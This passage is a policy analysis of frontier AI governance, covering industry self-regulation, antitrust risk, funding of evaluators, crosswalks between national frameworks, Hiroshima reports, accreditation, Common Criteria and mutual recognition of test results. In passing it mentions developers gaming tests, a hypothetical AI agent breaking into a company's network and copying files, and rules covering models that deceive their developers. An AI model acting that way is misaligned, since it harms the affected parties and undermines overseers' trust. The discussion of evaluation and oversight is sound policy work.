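FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) makes the usual case for self-regulation: firms know their own business, taxpayers do not have to pay, and an organisation with its own income can respond quickly. All three arguments apply to frontier AI, and the first is probably stronger there than in stockbroking, because few people outside the leading developers have worked on the newest models. A committee that has never seen a model's training process may not know which tests the developer can easily game.

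Large-scale testing also needs a lot of computing power. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money for this and for salaries high enough to attract good researchers. A government institute has to compete for the same people on a public budget.

Critics object to what the companies would do with this influence. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, published the best-known attack, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, on 13 September. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the big American laboratories a cartel that is using fear to gain control over everyone else. Cohere competes with them, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It later signed the Paris Declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests it can accept common standards if governments help write them.

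Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies a special status so that it could use their ratings in its capital rules, but it published no criteria for other agencies to qualify. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later, still only three agencies had the status, and they went on to give top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. His other example is a 1985 exemption from European competition law. Carmakers had sought it, arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their vehicles because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

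The rating agencies are a good warning about Hassabis's second stage, in which a frontier model would have to pass the body's tests to enter the American market. The comparison fits the Authority less well, because no law would require anyone to buy its approval. That could change if Congress or a regulator adopted the Authority's tests without reconsidering who had written them.

Critics can also point to FINRA's record. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. He also cites the consultancy SLCG, which identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved a new "restricted" label for risky brokers. FINRA had applied the label to none in the first year. A self-regulator without FINRA's legal powers or federal supervision may be even more lenient.

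Self-regulation can also be too hard on small companies. The Heritage Foundation argues that FINRA's rules helped drive small brokers out of business. The number of firms fell from the 3,895 it counted to about 3,200 in 2025, though mergers and market changes could explain much of the drop. Developers of open models fear similar harm, because they could face expensive reviews under standards they had little chance to influence. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board and exempt anyone below the frontier. The exemption would protect most small developers, but a few board seats would give the rest little protection if the large companies could outvote them.

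Testing before release matters more for open models, because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies. That is a good safety reason to include them, and a standard that covered only closed models would be hard to defend.

### Would it break competition law?

Gomez accuses the companies of asking to "bend competition rules". American law allows competitors to write standards together, but not to use them to shut out a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after a manufacturer used its influence on one of the society's committees to cast doubt on a competitor's boiler safety device. An AI company that helped write a test might likewise be tempted to use it to fail a cheaper competitor.

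Open membership, published reasons and appeals to independent people would reduce this risk. Agreeing on a method for testing cyber misuse would then be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend, because competitors would be limiting what they offer customers. Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. A slowdown might make AI safer, but good intentions do not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. American courts have sometimes given stock exchanges immunity for rules that the SEC closely supervises. The failure of the White House draft left the Authority with less power and, because it would have no comparable supervisor, less legal protection.

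### Can industry pay without controlling the result?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory. According to Kahn, he also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy offer a more detailed remedy. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The paper proposes splitting the work into three parts. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would evaluate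 the models.

Neutral funding would stop a company from using its contribution to influence the pass mark, but someone would have to supply it, and evaluators would still depend on companies for access. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want each company to commit to several years of both funding and model access in the same agreement, including access to models it uses only internally. A developer that disliked a result could not quietly withdraw one while keeping the other. They also advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of individual models.

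### Could three American companies set an international standard?

An association of AI companies would struggle to pass the WTO's test for an international body, though it could submit its documents to ISO and IEC for approval as Publicly Available Specifications.

Private companies have set worldwide standards in other ways. In 2006 five payment-card companies, four of them American, founded a council to manage a shared security standard for card data. Shops around the world follow it because their contracts for accepting cards require it. The card companies set rules for businesses that needed their networks, whereas the Authority's founders would mainly set rules for themselves. The founders could require their business customers to use their models safely, but that would not oblige another frontier developer to test its own models.

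If American law required frontier models to pass the Authority's tests, foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to take them, and other governments might rely on the results. Kahn compares the idea to drug safety, where many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Without such a law, the Authority would have to persuade foreign developers that its tests were worth taking.

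Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Allies may also worry about depending on Washington. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* mentions that the US government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. A foreign regulator could hardly repeat the Authority's tests on a model its staff were not allowed to use.

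Even without formal recognition, the Authority's methods could be used in more than one jurisdiction. Because the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 leave much of the testing to developers' judgment, the three founders could use one cyber test for both. Officials in both places could then compare the results more easily. The EU's AI Office could still reject the method or ask for a stricter threshold.

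Chinese developers would be much harder to bring in. Kahn describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best American models. Moonshot would have little reason to show an unreleased model to a body that its American competitors founded, especially after Bessent announced an investigation into whether Chinese companies were stealing American AI developers' intellectual property. Kahn also points out that even a compulsory test for the American market would miss a model that a government built for its own military. No company would need to sell that model in the United States, so the threat of losing American customers would have no effect.

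## Making separate standards work together

A developer can run one cyber test for both Brussels and Sacramento, but officials in each place still have to decide whether to accept it. Governments can connect separate rules in several ways, some of which require much more trust than others. A table comparing two documents requires little, since a company only has to read it carefully. Mutual recognition requires far more because a regulator relies partly on a foreign laboratory's work when deciding what can enter its own market.

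### Crosswalks

A crosswalk maps the requirements of one document onto those of another. Many existing crosswalks start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings to ISO/IEC standards on risk management, AI management systems and impact assessment, and to documents from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Governments supplied some of these mappings and industry supplied others, including Microsoft's mapping to ISO/IEC 42001.

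Under NIST's framework, an organisation should have a process for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its tolerance for risk. NIST's published table links this recommendation to three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, including those on assessing and treating AI risks. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can check its records for those clauses to see whether anything NIST recommends is missing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* similarly describes the 2023 mapping between the American and Singaporean frameworks as a guide to using one to meet the criteria of the other. A later mapping, from NIST (2025), covers generative AI.

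The mapping with Japan shows how little a crosswalk can establish. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the American framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business on 39 topics and marks 33 of them "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means that nobody identified a major conceptual difference, and that differences may still exist. Those 33 topics include risk tolerance, where the table matches seven parts of the American framework with a single section of a Japanese appendix, and AI incidents, where it matches three American parts with 26 Japanese ones.

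The six topics with recorded differences are more useful. For example, both governments tell companies to consider attacks on their AI systems, but NIST also recommends red-teaming. A company could therefore follow the Japanese text without having anyone try to attack its systems.

No regulator has to accept a crosswalk as proof of anything. NIST warns that listing one implies neither endorsement nor complete coverage. Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's first mapping to ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management standard, was based on a final draft of that standard and dates from January 2023. A revised mapping replaced it in August 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has compared several frameworks, found a particular shortage of comparisons of technical controls. A crosswalk can show that two countries both require a cyber test, but somebody has to examine the tests to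 find out whether they measure the same thing.

Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, proposes that ISO add regional annexes to its standards, so a company would meet the common text and then the annex for each market. This would make local additions easier to find. But SC 42's members would have to vote on one another's annexes, and an annex on China's prohibited content, for example, would be hard to get approved.

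### The Hiroshima reports

Another approach is to have companies answer one set of questions for all countries. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Companies publish their answers, so officials in any country can read them.

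Twenty organisations from ten countries tried out a draft of the OECD's reporting framework in the summer of 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. Participation then stalled, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026 (*Hiroshima AI Process*).

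The 25 did include some of the most important developers. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* The main finding, according to EACCNY, was that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. This is weak evidence about the industry, because the companies volunteered and described their own work. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not treat participation as an endorsement or a certificate.

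The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to report, but no leading Chinese developer did. The list also includes many small firms and a preparatory school. Their reports may help other small users of AI, but they will not show how to test a frontier model.

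A regulator could make the reports more valuable by counting parts of them towards compliance with its own disclosure rules. Companies would then have a reason to answer carefully, but also to have their lawyers remove informative details.

### Accrediting laboratories and certifiers

A regulator who receives a foreign test report needs some assurance that the laboratory is competent. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires capable staff, suitable methods, estimates of uncertainty and comparisons with other laboratories. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements with a similar purpose for the auditors who certify AI management systems. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories and certifiers against such standards. They also evaluate one another, so each can rely on the others' decisions.

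Until the end of 2025 two organisations ran the international accreditation arrangements, one mainly for laboratories (ILAC) and one mainly for certifiers (IAF). Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026, according to the page of the same name by BIPM, the international bureau for weights and measures. ILAC says a single mutual recognition arrangement will cover the work of the earlier two. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but a regulator can still insist on its own laboratory unless a law or treaty prevents it.

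Accreditation covers particular activities, so an accreditor would have to know how to run a cyber test of a frontier model properly. That requires a settled method and assessors who understand it.

The safety institutes' joint tests could help here. In a *proficiency test*, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results, and a laboratory that keeps getting odd results may lose its accreditation. The Network's joint tests work in much the same way, except that an institute faces no consequences for a wrong score. The Network's members could change this by agreeing before each test how close the scores must be, and by publishing which institutes missed the target.

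### What Common Criteria members accept

IT security offers the best precedent for countries recognising each other's test results. The Common Criteria are a shared standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept within limits. The vendor can therefore sell to several governments without paying for a new evaluation in each country.

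The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates and the rest only recognise them, so Ethiopia and Bangladesh can benefit without running a certification scheme. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises them. Its National Cyber Security Centre had seen limited demand and thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security overall.

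The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Evaluators examine a product more thoroughly at higher levels, but a higher level does not necessarily mean the product is more secure. At EAL 2 they do a fairly basic search for weaknesses. At EAL 4 they also look at source code, and at the highest levels they attempt much more skilled attacks.

Members recognise each other's certificates if they are based on a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. Without such a profile, they recognise certificates only up to EAL 2, plus the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws. They treat a certificate at a higher level as EAL 2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

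Members had previously recognised certificates up to EAL 4. Their management committee, meeting in Paris in September 2012, wanted more repeatable and comparable results, and every country agreed that collaborative profiles would help. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that two countries objected to the EAL 2 limit. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), from the testing laboratory atsec, was blunter. It said that the committee had failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard of evaluation, and that some countries had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. Because atsec sells evaluations, it had a commercial reason to dislike the limit. But its explanation is plausible, because results at higher levels depend more on the evaluator's skill, which a foreign government cannot easily check.

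The limit penalises unusual products, because nobody has yet written a collaborative profile for them. atsec (2012) pointed out that governments buying a product without a profile could share evaluation costs only up to EAL 2, whatever level they needed. Frontier AI would face this problem repeatedly, because models often acquire new abilities before a committee has agreed how to test for them.

Letting vendors choose the laboratory creates another weakness, because they may prefer one that asks fewer questions. The government's review is supposed to catch this, but Anderson and Fuloria warn in *Certification and Evaluation* that certification can very easily become "security theatre". If AI developers paid their own evaluators, the reviewers would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice a weak test.

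Common Criteria has also struggled with products that change. Certificates normally stay on the list for five years, which would be a long time for an AI model. A technical group called Common Criteria in the Cloud published its first guidance on evaluating products in the cloud only in February 2024. The group follows the WTO's six principles for international standards and is open to people who work in the field. AI evaluators face a similar problem because they usually test a model on somebody else's servers and cannot be sure that customers will get the same version next week.

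### Recognising a secret test

A collaborative profile works partly because everyone can read it. But the tasks in a cyber evaluation may have to stay secret, so a foreign regulator has to trust the skill of the institute that ran the test. Common Criteria members were unwilling to extend that kind of trust above EAL 2.

A smaller European group went further. Authorities from eight countries had signed the current version of its agreement, SOG-IS, when it took effect in April 2010, according to Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Members recognise certificates for most products up to EAL 4. For smart cards and certain secure hardware, they can recognise certificates above that level under special conditions, and ANSSI, the French agency, has recognition up to EAL 7. The EU has since introduced its own certification scheme, but the older agreement shows that governments will accept deep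 evaluations from a few close partners in a narrow field.

AI institutes could divide their work in a similar way. Many countries might accept one another's results on published tests, while a few institutes share secret cyber tasks among themselves. Other countries would have to take those institutes' conclusions largely on trust.

Institutes can check one another's tests to some extent without sharing the questions. Suppose two institutes each run their own secret test of hacking skill on the same five downloadable models. If the tests had nothing in common, the two rankings would match exactly only once in 120 times. A match would therefore suggest that the tests measure something in common, but that might not be hacking skill. A hacking test and a history quiz might also rank the models alike, because some models are better at everything. The institutes should therefore choose models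 with similar general ability but different hacking skills.

They also need to be careful about what they ask partners to recognise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British institute's own statement that evaluations cannot yet act as "certification", meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. An institute can show that a model can break into a network by recording it doing so, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model can't, because a more skilful tester might succeed.

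Governments could agree that if one institute demonstrated a dangerous ability, its partners would require further tests or safeguards straight away. If it found nothing, they could still run their own tests. The demonstration would have to be realistic. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

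### Equivalence under the WTO agreement

A government can also accept another country's rules without requiring the same test. Article 2.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting one another's technical regulations as equivalent, even when they differ. The accepting government must be satisfied that the foreign regulation adequately fulfils the objectives of its own regulation. For example, if Japan introduced a compulsory cyber test, it could exempt a model tested under EU rules.

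This route requires no shared standard or new treaty, but it only obliges a government to consider equivalence, and the government may then refuse. It is also unclear whether the existing treaty applies to AI services. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is stricter. It requires a country to accept a foreign measure if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that the measure achieves the importing country's chosen level of protection. A similar rule for frontier AI would work only if governments had chosen a level of protection, and most have not.

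Equivalence can be one-way and cover a single duty. California's SB 53 lets state officials designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The law gives officials no such option for European or Japanese rules.

### Ten jurisdictions

If ten jurisdictions connect their standards in pairs, each needs an agreement with each of the other nine. Counting each pair once gives 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 agreements. If each jurisdiction instead maps its standard to one shared reference, they need 10 mappings.

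| Jurisdictions | Agreements between pairs | Mappings to one reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 11 | 55 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

The difference grows when rules change. Suppose all ten revise their standards once in a year, at different times. Each revision affects nine agreements, so officials must make 90 updates. With a shared reference, they must make only 10, although if the reference itself changes, they must check every mapping.

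However, a mapping does less than an agreement. It shows a regulator what a foreign test covered, but each of the ten jurisdictions still has to decide whether to accept evidence from each of the other nine, which makes 90 separate decisions. Common Criteria members avoid most of these decisions by all signing the same terms, and ten AI regulators could do the same once they had a reference to base the terms on.

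The reference also has to be broad enough. Suppose it lists 100 testing requirements, and jurisdictions A and B each impose 80 of them. They share between 60 and 80, so evidence prepared for A covers at least three-quarters of what B requires, and possibly all of it. The mappings show which parts are missing. If the reference listed only the requirements that every jurisdiction imposes, it could be empty, because five jurisdictions that each leave out a different 20 would have none in common.

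NIST's framework already works as an informal reference, since the crosswalks from Singapore, Japan and South Korea all map to it. A company could use these crosswalks to compare Singapore's rules with Japan's. But an American agency can rewrite the framework at any time, which makes it a poor common reference for China and a slightly risky one for everyone else. SC 42's planned testing standard would be more neutral, if the committee finishes it.

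### One evaluation in three jurisdictions

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer tests a new model's ability to attack computer networks. It keeps the transcripts and settings, and an outside evaluator repeats part of the testing. Three months after release, an agent built on the model breaks into another company's network and copies its files. Nobody is hurt. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, is subject to California's SB 53, and follows Japan's voluntary guidelines.

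| | EU | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs and transcripts | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse, and add tests of the safeguards in Japanese |
| Outside evaluation | Reuse if the evaluator meets the Code's conditions | Reuse, and describe the evaluator's role publicly | Reuse |
| Judgement that the risk is acceptable | Write for the AI Office | Check again against the state's definition of catastrophic risk | Check again against the guidelines |
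| Report on the evaluation | Send a detailed report to the AI Office | Rewrite as a public summary | Reuse parts in a Hiroshima report |
| Facts of the incident | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Decision to report the incident | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Decide again; a report may not be compulsory | Decide again; the guidelines set no fixed deadline |

The developer can reuse the testing, which is the expensive part. If the AI Office asks for a stronger effort to draw out the model's abilities, the new results will also be useful in California and Japan. Tests of the safeguards transfer less easily, because a model may refuse a request in English but grant it in Japanese. In the Network's joint tests, AI judges were also unreliable in Japanese, so people would have to check the grades.

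A developer has to judge risk separately under each standard, even if it reaches the same answer each time. California defines catastrophic risk by the scale of deaths, injuries or damage, while the Code covers a wider set of harms. A sentence such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" means little until the reader knows which harms the developer considered.

One factual record of the incident could serve all three governments. It would give the model version, the times, what the agent did, who was affected and how the developer stopped it. Each government's rules would still determine whether the developer had to send it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The developer might therefore have to report copied files to the EU but not to California. If the files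 contained personal data, privacy laws could require further reports to different officials.

The crosswalk between the American and Japanese documents lists "No differences noted" for AI incidents. That may be fair as a comparison of concepts, but a compliance officer with five days to file a report needs a table showing what triggers a report in each jurisdiction, when it is due and where to send it. Governments could produce one without agreeing on a single safety threshold. They could also accept a common form, with a shared description of the incident and a page for each jurisdiction's extra questions.

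### A network or a single body?

Crosswalks, shared forms and recognition agreements are needed only if many institutions keep making rules. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that they should, because a central body would be premature and too slow for such a fast-changing technology. It prefers a "network of networks", in which different groups of governments, companies and experts take on different jobs. If one group fails, others can continue, and overlapping efforts let governments see which approach works.

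Their best example is the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI, which the OECD developed into principles that influenced the G20. The Hiroshima code spread in a similar way, and by early 2025 it had the support of 49 governments outside the G7. In both cases a small group started quickly and others joined later, without waiting for a new treaty. But the code is voluntary, and supporting a voluntary code is much easier than accepting a foreign laboratory's test results.

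Kerry and colleagues also compare AI governance with the internet, which has no central governing body. They admit that the internet spread harmful information and needed security added later. The comparison is also weak because companies adopt internet protocols without outside pressure, but not safety standards. They mention Metcalfe's law, which relates a network's effects to the square of the number of points it connects. The number of bilateral agreements also grows roughly with the square of the number of parties, so without a shared reference the paperwork grows about as fast as the benefits.

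Having several institutions also lets companies choose between rules, and Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that divergent regulation can let companies play one system off against another. Mutual recognition makes this **forum shopping** more rewarding, because if ten countries accept one another's certificates, a developer needs only the most lenient certifier. A single body would remove that choice, but the countries can also reduce it by inspecting one another's certifiers and suspending recognition of a bad one.

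Some problems may be no institution's responsibility. The copied files in the example could fall outside California's reporting rule, and no institution has the job of noticing such gaps. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a coordinator for AI standards, but in the Global Digital Compact that September, governments instead called on the existing standards bodies to collaborate. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement, a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of a dangerous model. That would give the network real responsibility, but it would need a way to settle disagreements between institutes, and it would then start to resemble a single body.

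Common Criteria partly supports the fear that standards will drift towards the weakest common rule. Members that could not agree on how to do demanding evaluations settled on recognising less demanding ones. They did not have to lower their own requirements, though, and a government that wanted a deeper evaluation could still pay for it. The parties to a recognition agreement for AI could state explicitly that it sets a minimum. Developers would then put pressure on stricter countries by asking why they should do more there than those countries' partners accept.

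Small countries have the most to lose from a crowded system. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow SC 42, the OECD, the UN talks and the Shanghai organisation while also reading its neighbours' test reports. Kerry and colleagues want poorer countries to have better access to standards bodies, but access to more meetings is of limited use to a government with nobody to send. Recognising foreign certificates, as Ethiopia does under Common Criteria, takes much less work, but it makes a country depend on other governments' judgement about which products are safe enough, including products those governments want to export.
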